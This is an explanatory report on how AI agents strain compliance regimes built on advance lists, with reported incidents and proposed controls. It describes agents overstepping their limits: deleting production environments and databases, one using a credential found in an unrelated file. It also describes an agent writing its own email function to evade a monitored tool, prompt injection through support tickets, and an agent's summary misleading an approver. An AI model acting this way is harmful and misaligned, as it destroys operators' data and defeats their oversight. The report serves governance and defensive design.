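# Safety and compliance rules that depend on listing actions in advance, and how AI agents strain them

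## How agents choose actions at run time, and what an advance list guarantees

Many safety and compliance rules depend on an advance list. Before a system goes into use, someone writes down what it may do, what it is for or what could go wrong with it, and someone else approves the document. IT departments approve changes to live systems this way, regulators certify medical devices for a stated use, and companies record their purposes for processing personal data. The approval is useful as long as the system stays within what the document describes.

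An AI agent works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, carrying it out through software and reading the result. Because it chooses its actions as it works, it may take some that no approved document lists. Organisations now connect agents to databases, email accounts and command lines, so this has become a practical problem for the people who run and rely on rules that depend on listing actions in advance.

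### The agent loop

Most current agents are built around a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. "Plan" here means only that the model produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it.

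A tool is a piece of software that the agent can call, such as a database query, an email sender or a command line. The model receives the task and a description of each tool, and it answers with a tool call, which names one tool and gives its arguments, such as an address and a message for the email sender. The software around the model, called the harness, executes the call and returns the result to the model. The model then writes either another call or a final answer. Conventional workflow software also calls tools, but in an order that a programmer fixed beforehand. An agent's model chooses each call using the results of earlier ones, so nobody can specify the fifth call before the fourth has returned.

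*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses the example of preparing a quarterly report. Suppose a company gives an agent this task and six approved tools, one each to query a customer database, query a finance database, read web pages, run code, make charts and send email. Two runs might go as follows.

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Query the customer database for the quarter's sales | Query the finance database for revenue and costs |
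| 2 | Query the finance database for costs | Query the customer database to explain a gap in the revenue figures |
| 3 | Draw the charts | Read competitors' prices on the web |
| 4 | Email the report to the finance director | Write and run a script that merges the figures |
| 5 | | Draw the charts |
| 6 | | Email the report to a management mailing list that includes an outside accountant |

Both runs finish the task with approved tools. An agent's path is the sequence of tool calls it makes in one run. Only the second path sends customer information outside the company.

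In tests, agents vary between runs, though less than the loop would allow. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 19 office-style tasks with ten simulated tools, running each task ten times per model. The ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct tool orders, depending on the model. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour in every run, the choice and order of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. Vague requests lowered both scores. Yagubyan found no link between varying arguments and failed tasks, since many of the differences were only in the wording of a search query or the format of a date. A changed argument can still matter for compliance, for example when it sends a confidential report to a different recipient.

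Newer and stronger models still vary from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times and switched off deliberate randomness wherever the provider allowed it. The agents chose similar types of action each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

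### Three ways an action escapes the list

An agent can combine listed tools in a sequence that nobody listed. It can use a listed general-purpose tool, one with practically unlimited uses, for a purpose nobody anticipated. It can also use a tool, script or subordinate agent created during the run. Run B above includes the first two, and its script is a small example of the third.

The number of possible sequences of tool calls grows too fast for anyone to review them individually. An agent with 20 tools has 20 options at every call, so over 10 calls it has 20^10 possible sequences, or about 10^13. A reviewer who read one per second would need more than 300,000 years. The count is even larger if it includes the arguments passed to each tool. If each tool accepted only 100 different arguments, the agent would have 2,000 options at every call and about 10^33 possible sequences.

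Most of those sequences are pointless, and an agent will never produce them. Yagubyan found only a handful of tool orders per task, but a list compiled from a few dozen runs describes only the agent's habits on the test tasks, which in Yagubyan's benchmark usually took a few calls. Approving that list doesn't guarantee what the agent will do when a database returns something odd at step two, and people want a guarantee for such unusual runs. Approving individual tools doesn't make their combinations safe either. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a database read is harmless by itself but may be a data leak if an email to an outside address follows it. In another of their examples, a customer service agent opens a support ticket in which an attacker has hidden instructions, follows them and discloses account data, even though opening tickets and answering customers are both part of its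 job.

An approval form gives each tool one line, but a general-purpose tool can allow so many actions that the list no longer limits what the agent can do. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorted agent tools by function after a workshop with about 140 experts. Its *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* puts calculators and calendars in the same classification as code execution and control of a whole computer, but describes tools such as code execution as "plausibly unlimited" unless the developer constrains them.

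Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is an extreme case. Its programming interface has more than 2,500 endpoints, each a separate operation that outside software can request, and describing each one as a tool would overfill a model's working memory. *Code Mode*, by Carey, explains that the company therefore gives agents just two tools. One searches the catalogue of operations, and the other executes code that the agent writes to use them. When Cloudflare launches a new product, agents can operate it at once through the same two tools. A list of tools that a reviewer approved last year would therefore be unchanged today, even though it now allows more actions. The agent is still limited by the permissions the user selects when connecting it, and its code runs in a sealed environment that blocks outside connections by default. These limits are also lists, but they cover only what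 the agent can reach and don't specify what it will do there.

An advance list cannot include tools that an agent creates during a run. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming agent that starts with only a command line and writes further tools as it works. On a sample of 50 software repair problems, it wrote an average of 3.3 tools per problem and solved 76% of the problems, compared with 62% when it could not create tools. One tool, which it needed for a particular bug, displayed library catalogue records in a specialised file format. Xia and colleagues decided against making such tools beforehand because the need for a tool often becomes clear only partway through a problem, and the agent keeps revising the tools it has made. Stronger models benefited from managing their own tools, but the weakest one tested went from solving 44% of problems to 14%, so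 a ban on run-time tools is likely to reduce performance more as models improve.

The same ability can let an agent get around a control that looked secure. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that bypasses the email tool its owner monitors by writing its own function for sending email.

New tools can also come from outside the agent. Many agents reach external software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that allows a server's tools to change over time. According to the protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application combines the tools of all connected servers into one registry for the model and can subscribe to notices of new or modified tools. A server's operator can therefore change which tools an agent can use, possibly months after someone at the deploying company approved the original set.

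Some agents create other agents. The launch announcement for Kimi K2.5, a January 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes swarms of up to 100 sub-agents making up to 1,500 tool calls, with no predefined sub-agents or workflow. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for the model's successor, K2.6. An approver can list "may create sub-agents" as a permitted action, but that entry does not specify what each sub-agent will do.

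How much of this an organisation faces depends on which agents it has deployed. Kaptein and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that most agents inside companies lacked unrestricted code execution. In consultations with Australian industry, Reid and colleagues found that companies limited their customer-facing agents to narrow jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents. Agents with more freedom mostly did internal work, such as programming and research, where a person or an automatic test could check the output. An advance list fits the narrow agents fairly well, but it fits the others less well as they gain the freedom that makes them useful.

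### What the list does for a regime

A regime's guarantee is what outsiders, such as customers, auditors or regulators, can rely on once someone has followed the procedure. The advance list supports that guarantee by establishing what the assessors reviewed, who is responsible for it, and what counts as a deviation.

In the quarterly-report case, the assessor looked at six tools and perhaps a few trial runs. The approval is evidence only about those, not about a script the agent later wrote. A reader of the approval form cannot tell that such a script will exist.

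An advance list also assigns responsibility, since whoever approved an action answers for it and whoever departed from the list answers for the departure. When an agent takes an unlisted step, no person has departed from the list. The provider, which built the system, can say it did not choose the tools, and the deployer, which put the system to use, can say it did not choose the step. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) shows that the provider often cannot write the list because the model selects its actions from tools that the customer defines, such as one that refunds an order, and the provider has never seen them. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, for the business process it carries out and for the guardrails around it, partly because dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent as they deter an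 employee. Naming that party settles whom to call after an incident, but it does not tell them what they are answering for.

Whether a run deviates from the list depends on how detailed the list is. If the list contains only the names of tools, both runs in the table conform to it, including the one that sent customer information to an outsider. If it contains exact steps, Run B deviates at its first call because it opens the finance database before the customer database, which harms nobody. The findings of Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step list would constantly cause false alarms like this, since agents tend to perform similar actions in a different order. A useful list needs to be detailed enough to reveal harmful variation without flagging harmless variation, and that level of detail may not exist for a general-purpose tool.

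Regimes also differ in what they list, so they fail at different points. IT change management lists changes, human approval covers actions, export controls list items of technology, data protection law requires stated purposes, and a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate) works through hazards. Run B altered no live system, so a board that approves changes would have had nothing to review. Its purpose matched the one on file, management reporting, at least until customer records reached the accountant. An export officer would ask whether the attachment contained controlled technical data and where the accountant was. A hazard analysis that covered wrong figures but not a leak through a mailing list would have missed the event.

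We can compare the regimes by asking what each one lists, what the list guarantees, how a choice at run time can defeat that guarantee, and what repair exists.

Most of the available repairs are versions of three remedies. An allowlist is a list of permitted tools, commands or destinations, and the software refuses everything else. A runtime gate is a check outside the agent that allows or blocks each proposed action before it takes effect, or refers it to someone else for a decision. Post-hoc audit is the review of recorded actions after they have taken effect.

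The remedies depend on one another. In the design that *Five Primitives* proposes, a gate blocks any action that has no definition yet. The refusal shows the operator what is missing, and the operator adds a definition so that the gate can evaluate the action next time. The list therefore grows with use. Auditing becomes harder, because once definitions can change, a record that names an action no longer shows what the name meant at the time. The proposed solution is to keep every version of a definition unaltered and have each record point to the version then in force.

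## IT change management and the AWS outage of December 2025

IT change management procedures require changes to live computer systems (production systems) to be approved before anyone makes them. Many organisations base their procedures on the Information Technology Infrastructure Library (ITIL), a collection of guidance on running IT services. Companies already use AI agents to write software, repair faults and operate cloud services, so agents often make the kinds of change these procedures cover.

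### Change classes and the control CM-3

ITIL divides changes into standard, normal and emergency changes, each with its own approval process. The US Internal Revenue Service's *2.125.1 Change Management Policy* (2026) uses all three for the agency's systems.

A standard change is a low-risk change that follows a pre-approved procedure. ServiceNow, which sells change management software, says in its guide *Change types* that standard changes are made often, follow repeatable steps and have a proven history of success. Each one therefore needs no approval from a colleague or a board. Restarting a web server from a written checklist might qualify.

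A normal change needs its own assessment. Suppose an engineer at the IRS wants to move a database to a new server. The engineer records a change request, and reviewers identify the systems the move affects and the risks to operations and security. A change advisory board, a group that reviews proposed changes, can make a recommendation. Someone who will not do the work then authorises the move. The team carries it out within a scheduled period, with a tested way to reverse it or recover from a failure. Where practical, someone who did not take part checks the result.

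Emergency changes are for resolving serious incidents or preventing major disruption. Staff can use a faster approval route and complete part of the assessment later, but they must review the change afterwards.

US federal security standards contain a matching control, CM-3, in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). CSF Tools' *CM-3* reprints the control, which requires an organisation to decide which types of change to control, review each proposal with security and privacy in mind, document the decision, implement approved changes and keep records of them. Systems in the catalogue's high tier also need software that blocks changes until they are approved. In the moderate tier, staff must test changes before completing them, but the automatic block is optional, so an organisation can trust staff to wait for approval and still comply.

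When everyone follows these procedures, an outsider can rely on every change to a production system tracing back to an authorised request, and on someone knowing how to undo it. An auditor who finds the database on its new server can look up who asked for the move, who approved it and what the team planned to do if it failed. The procedures don't guarantee that the move will go well.

An engineer who asks an agent to fix a fault cannot describe the change in a request, because the agent has not chosen it yet. Another NIST control, CM-5, limits system changes to qualified and authorised people, but an agent working with such a person's permissions can still make a change that nobody requested.

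### The outage and the two accounts of it

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had an outage involving Kiro, a coding agent it had launched that July. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use to examine their AWS costs was interrupted for 13 hours.

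In cloud computing, an environment is roughly the machines, settings and data that a service runs on. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is an ordinary way to fix a fault in a test system. In production, customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and described the resulting outages as "small but entirely foreseeable".

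Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It attributed the interruption to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions the engineer was working under). The company said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It added that only one service, AWS Cost Explorer, had failed, in one of 39 geographic regions, and that no customer had contacted Amazon about it. GeekWire identified the region as mainland China. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved and that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

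The two accounts overlap more than the headlines suggested. Amazon said the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which fits the employees' statement that an agent inherits its operator's permissions. In its rebuttal, Amazon did not deny that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment or that no second person had approved the change. It called the interruption "brief" but gave no duration.

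Amazon is right that the failure depended on the agent's permissions. The agent could not have deleted the environment with a narrower role, and an engineer with the role it had could have deleted it by hand. Automation without a language model can also cause larger outages than this one. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted services such as Alexa and Snapchat, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software (Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*).

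The permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it happened. An engineer working by hand would have had to decide to delete the environment before typing the command, and could have stopped then to file a request. Here the engineers had handed that decision to the agent. Amazon called the incident "user error, not AI error", but an incident can involve both.

Amazon's other defence was that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. The senior employee's remark suggests that this setting was off, in which case nobody approved the deletion, but Amazon has not settled the matter publicly. If the setting was on, the approval came from the engineer running the agent, who was the only person in a position to give it. Either way, the change lacked the independent authorisation that a normal change requires.

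Amazon and the employees both had reasons to slant their accounts. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and some of the employees, who spoke anonymously, were unhappy about a target for 80% of developers to use AI coding tools every week. An official post-mortem could resolve the remaining questions, but Amazon's is internal. The Stack, a technology news site, observed that AWS publishes a full post-mortem for only about one incident a year. On the available evidence, the employees' description of events is largely unchallenged, and Amazon has correctly identified a control that failed.

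The two sides also disagree about a second incident. The employees said an earlier outage had involved another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had occurred elsewhere within Amazon, so the denial concerned whether AWS was affected, not whether the event happened.

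### What Amazon changed afterwards

After the December outage, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not defined a "peer" or specified whether the rule covered access for an agent.

The wording matters because approving access is different from approving a change. Suppose a colleague agrees that an engineer's agent can access production to fix a billing fault. Ten minutes later, the agent decides to delete the environment, a change the colleague never reviewed. For the review to cover that change, the colleague would have to check the deletion after the agent proposes it and before it takes effect. This could soon overload reviewers if agents propose many changes.

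In March 2026, the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported a stricter rule in Amazon's retail business. It described a briefing note about a "trend of incidents" whose characteristics included "Gen-AI assisted changes". According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off any AI-assisted change.

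Amazon said in a public correction that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false and that the incidents had not involved AWS. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

Amazon probably did increase scrutiny of some changes, which its denial does not rule out, but the reported sign-off rule is not an established fact. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports a narrower denial, that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off on *every* AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.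 Someone also removed a reference to AI-assisted changes from the meeting document before the meeting.

The one incident that Amazon linked to an AI tool shows a different weakness. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Because a person carried out the change, an ordinary change request could have described it accurately, but the request would still have been based on wrong information. A second engineer who knew the wiki was out of date might have noticed the error.

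### PocketOS and a credential found during the run

Engineers at AWS had given the agent a task in production, but an agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the production database while working outside production. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, this happened on 24 April 2026 during a routine task in staging, the separate environment where developers test software before releasing it. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, identified the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

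The agent found that a credential did not match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token, which works like a password for software, that it had found in a file unrelated to its task. The token was meant for managing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production data. The volume contained the live database and its recent backups, and one call to Railway's programming interface erased them all with no confirmation step.

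The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details, because some come from the agent's own explanation of what it did. A language model's account of its reasons is weak evidence. The data loss is much better established, since PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup and was missing reservations and customer sign-ups until Railway restored the rest of the data. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway restored it from off-site disaster backups.

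PocketOS got its data back, but the recovery does not satisfy the second half of the guarantee. The IRS policy requires a team to have a validated way to reverse or recover from a change before making it, and PocketOS learned which copies had survived only after the deletion.

The IRS policy did not bind either company, and there is no evidence of what formal change procedures PocketOS had. The policy's definitions still help show at which step each class would have stopped applying.

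| Change class | AWS, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: follows an approved, repeatable procedure | Stops when the agent chooses its own way to fix the issue | Covers routine staging work at most, and stops when the agent decides to delete a volume |
| Normal: needs assessment and authorisation first | Stops at authorisation, because no second person approves the deletion | Never starts, because nobody has requested a production change |
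| Emergency: responds to a serious incident, with later review | Fits the repair after the outage begins; no account describes the original issue as a serious incident | Fits the recovery of the data, but not the deletion, since a mismatched credential in staging is not an emergency |

In both cases, people could classify the work only by the task they had given the agent. "Fix this issue" and "work on staging" may each have described low-risk work. The risk changed during the run, when the agent chose a particular tool call, and no one reclassified the work then. A human engineer can also move from a low-risk task into a dangerous one, but usually has time to notice, whereas the agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

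A better change request probably would not have prevented the deletion in the PocketOS case. A careful reviewer of the staging task would have checked the staging system and the agent's assigned tools, but the token was in neither place. To prevent the deletion, someone would have had to find the token beforehand and reduce its permissions, or Railway would have had to require a separate confirmation before deleting a production volume.

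### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is an older protection in change management against one person making a bad change alone. It requires different people to request, authorise, carry out and check a change. The IRS policy bars any individual from having "end-to-end control" of a change request. Staff can depart from this rule for emergency changes, but they must document and justify the departure and examine it in the later review.

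The usual justification for the rule is that it guards against dishonesty. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, which reprints NIST's control, identifies the danger as abuse of authorised privileges, which is harder when a wrongdoer needs an accomplice. Separation also catches honest mistakes. For especially important components, NIST offers a stricter option, dual authorisation, in which two people must approve and implement a change. Both must be qualified to tell whether the proposed change correctly implements what was approved, and both are accountable for it.

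An agent can perform all these duties in a single run, diagnosing the fault, choosing a remedy, carrying it out and reporting whether it worked. If the agent uses an engineer's account, the system's records may show only that the engineer made the change.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. A setup mistake on a new laptop led the automation to treat the production system as safe to delete, and it erased a database holding years of course material. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He later wrote that letting the agent both make and execute the changes had removed checks that should have prevented the deletion.

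### An experiment with separated roles

One possible fix is to divide the work among several programs, so that the one proposing a change cannot also apply it. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) tested this approach on Postgres, a widely used database program. PostgresAI sells database monitoring, cloning and consulting services, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

The company gave AI models maintenance tasks on live Postgres clusters. Each cluster had a primary server, which accepts changes, and a standby server, which copies them, and both were under load from simultaneous queries. This setup exposes errors that a simple test of the commands would miss. For example, a command that adds a rule to a table may be valid but need exclusive use of the table. If a slow report is already reading the table, the command waits, every new query waits behind it, and customers experience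 an outage.

Models acting alone caused 13 measured harms, and greater ability did not prevent them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the highest score in the benchmark, yet in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated requirement not to restart the database. Three attempts broke the live primary server. The other two ended during a rehearsal only because the results crossed a threshold in the model's plan.

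PostgresAI's alternative has three roles. The Analyst, an AI model, investigates the problem and writes a change request, but has no permission to alter the production database. The Auditor, a separate model, examines the request along with measurements from a rehearsal on a clone (a working copy of the database cluster), and can approve the request, reject it or send it back. The Actor, a conventional program without a language model, applies the approved steps and is the only component that can write to production.

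This design restores much of the normal-change procedure. The Analyst still chooses what to do at run time, but it must write down its choice before the change takes effect. The Actor then carries out only those steps. The rehearsal resembles another of NIST's controls, under which staff analyse a change in a separate test environment before making it. If AWS had rehearsed Kiro's plan this way, it would probably have seen the cost service go down during the rebuild.

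PostgresAI tested the design by replaying the changes that models had already made. The rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the other 378. Several caveats apply to these figures.

The design blocked 12 of only 13 harmful cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its true blocking rate runs from about 64% to almost 100%. PostgresAI states that the replay was retrospective and in-sample, so it did not test the design on fresh cases. The replay also did not show how an Analyst would respond to a rejection in live use. The Analyst might find a safer method, or keep revising the request until the Auditor accepted it.

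The approval figure may also include mistaken approvals. PostgresAI's summary of the article refers to 99.7% of "safe" changes, but the 378 changes were "safe or unclassified". If some of the unclassified changes were harmful, the figure counts their approval as a success.

Some errors got past individual checks. xAI's Grok 4.7 removed indexes, which are structures that speed up searches, because they appeared unused on the primary server. The rehearsal had covered only that server, but a second server that handled read requests depended on the indexes, and its performance collapsed. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model acting as the Auditor, approved a change that had finished quickly on a small table but would have locked the full-sized table for much longer. Claude Haiku 5.5 made the opposite mistake, overreacting to noisy measurements and blocking almost everything. Rehearsals are useful only to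 the extent that the copy resembles the real system and the Auditor interprets the results correctly.

Separating the roles also doesn't settle who is responsible. PostgresAI wants one experienced engineer to be able to oversee 1,000 database clusters, and at that scale a person could not examine most changes. The record would include a request, a rehearsal and an approval, but the approval would come from a model. The engineer would mostly be answering for decisions they had never seen, whereas NIST's dual authorisation requires two people who answer for the change.

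The design also depends on the Actor being the only route to production. PocketOS's agent had no authorised route to the production database either, but a token it found in a file gave it access. An Analyst that found a similar token could bypass both the Auditor and the Actor, so a company adopting this design would first have to remove or restrict every other credential the agent could reach.

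## Human approval of each action

In change management, someone approves a description of the work before it starts. Many organisations also require approval just before a particular payment, purchase or deletion. This lets an agent choose its own actions, as long as a person approves each one that matters.

### From approval workflows to permission prompts

A conventional approval workflow starts from a known type of request. An insurance claim or a purchase order arrives on a form, and the software sends it to someone with authority over that type, usually up to a limit. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose rules allow payouts below $5,000 without senior review. The paper also distinguishes access from authority, since a junior underwriter's login may let them approve cover for an $8.2 million property even though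 the rules reserve that decision for a senior colleague.

Coding agents copy this arrangement with permission prompts. The software shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no before running it. By default, Claude Code originally needed the user's approval for every file write and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's command line), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that limits where it can write and whether it can reach the network, and it asks for approval to go beyond those limits. The user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session.

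A permission prompt lacks much of the older workflow. The request can be any command the model composes, so nobody has matched it to a suitable approver. It goes to whoever is running the agent. The basic prompt has no equivalent of the $5,000 limit, so a new employee sees the same prompt as the head of engineering.

Requiring human approval of each action is meant to guarantee that a competent person judges the action before it takes effect. Amazon reportedly introduced a sign-off rule of this kind for AI-assisted changes, though the company disputes the report. Approval suits agents in principle because the request comes after the agent has chosen an action, so nobody has to predict it. The guarantee holds only if the approver actually evaluates the request.

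### Too many requests

Suppose a company's agents produce 2,000 approval requests a day and each takes a minute to review. Reviewing them all would take about 33 hours, a full day's work for more than four people. One reviewer working an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds per request.

The approver is often busy with something else. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that an agent's user is pursuing their own goal while authorising steps, tracking the agent's plan and trying to foresee what could go wrong. One developer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, said that approval prompts defeat the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

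Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person and level of risk. When requests exceed that limit, the company slows the system, pauses its less important agents or brings in more reviewers. This protects the quality of the reviews, but the company loses some of the speed it wanted from agents.

### What approvers do with the requests

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that users were careless.

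By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover a whole programming language, such as Python, and a Python script can do almost anything. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. In those sessions, no one judges individual actions unless the user chooses to watch.

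Anthropic tested whether people who do see an approval prompt would notice a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers and told them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

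Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for replacing prompts with an automated check. The testers worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own systems. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The true rate for working developers could be well above 13.6% and still be too low to support the guarantee.

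Developers also report approving agents' requests without close review. Salerno and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners, and about a third of those who answered said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. About a fifth said they approved requests by default. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. A company therefore can't assume that its most careful code reviewers also read permission requests closely.

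Warning people about the risks may not help much. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. These are associations in a volunteer sample, so they don't show that knowing about problems makes anyone careless.

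In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people for seven months as they repeatedly reviewed agents' code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. Between the earliest and latest tenths of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

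The agents may have improved during those months, in which case approving more of their code was reasonable. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits better because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. That is suggestive, but reviewers would also comment less if they were finding fewer faults in better code. The study also covers finished code, which reviewers can spend hours on, so it may understate how much people habituate to prompts that hold up their work.

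Mitchell and colleagues worry that the approver may gradually become less competent. They draw on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets at the skills needed to take over. A developer who has spent two years approving an agent's database commands may no longer be able to tell a bad one from a good one. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, but the guarantee does depend on the approver being competent as well as attentive.

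### What the request leaves out

Even an expert who reads every word of a request can approve a harmful action if the request omits relevant facts. In the quarterly-report example, the prompt at the last step of Run B might show an email going to a management mailing list without mentioning that the agent read customer records four steps earlier or that an accountant is on the list. Whether the email is acceptable depends on both facts.

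One of Kaptein and colleagues' three objections to relying on human approval is that it is incomplete, because the steps leading to the request may already contain the violation. In their example, a financial firm keeps its advisers, who know about pending deals, separate from its traders. An advisory agent reads about a deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent, whose answer may combine information that the firm must keep apart. Each agent has stayed within its permissions, and someone who approves the next step sees an ordinary request.

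They also argue that approval can be gamed, since an attacker can lead an agent to the approval point through steps that each look innocent. Finally, they object that approval does not scale, because a fleet of agents generates more requests than people can meaningfully review.

The agent's description of its work can also mislead the approver. Bhadane and colleagues describe an invented underwriting case in which software extracts three separate exceptions to the insurer's guidelines from a property application. The agent summarises them as "one material issue" and recommends issuing the policy, and a junior underwriter approves it based on that summary. Bhadane and colleagues propose storing the extracted facts separately from the agent's statements about them, so that a reviewer or a program can compare the two.

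Showing the approver the whole path would deal with some of this, but it would make each review longer. A path can include the agent's reasoning, every tool call with its arguments, and messages between sub-agents. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped an agent's reasoning or stopped reading it early because of time, fatigue or too much information. If each request took five minutes to review instead of one, reviewing the 2,000 requests would take 167 hours a day.

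### An approval that goes out of date

Circumstances can change between an approval and the action it permits. In the main example from Bhadane and colleagues, the insurer with the $5,000 limit lets an agent settle claims below that amount. The agent approves a claim at $4,800, but before the money goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but if the payment system still relies on it, the insurer pays the claim without the senior review that the rules require.

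A human approver can have the same problem. In the underwriting case, a senior underwriter properly reviews the three exceptions and approves the policy, but an inspector then reports a fourth exception.

Bhadane and colleagues propose a controller, a program that sits between the agent and the systems it acts on. The controller distinguishes an approval, which is a recorded decision, from an allowance, which is current permission to carry out that decision. It logs every relevant event and never erases an entry. With each decision, it stores all the facts and rules the decision depended on, which here include the claim amount, the $5,000 limit and the agent's authority. If a later event changes any of these, the allowance lapses.

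| Event | Payment system that trusts the first approval | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| The agent approves the claim at $4,800 | Records the approval | Records the approval and what it depended on, and issues an allowance |
| The estimate rises to $7,200 | Does nothing | Cancels the allowance and sends the claim for senior review |
| The payment falls due | Pays | Holds the payment, because no current allowance exists |
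| A senior reviewer approves the claim | | Checks all the requirements again and issues a new allowance |

The agent has no credentials for the payment system. A separate connector holds them and, immediately before paying, confirms that the allowance is current. The confirmation and the payment instruction form a single step in the log, so no new estimate can arrive between them. Unrelated events do not affect the allowance. If the estimate rose and then fell back to $4,800, the old allowance would stay cancelled and the controller would have to decide again. The controller applies fixed rules without using a language model, so an auditor can replay any decision and get the same result.

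Bhadane and colleagues tested the design on 42 cases they had written themselves, each a scripted sequence of events with no live agent. In 15 of them, a later event invalidated an approval. The controller identified all 15 and held 14 of the actions in time. In the other case, the action had gone out while its approval was still valid, and the controller arranged compensation afterwards. A simpler system that decided once and never checked again caught none of the 15.

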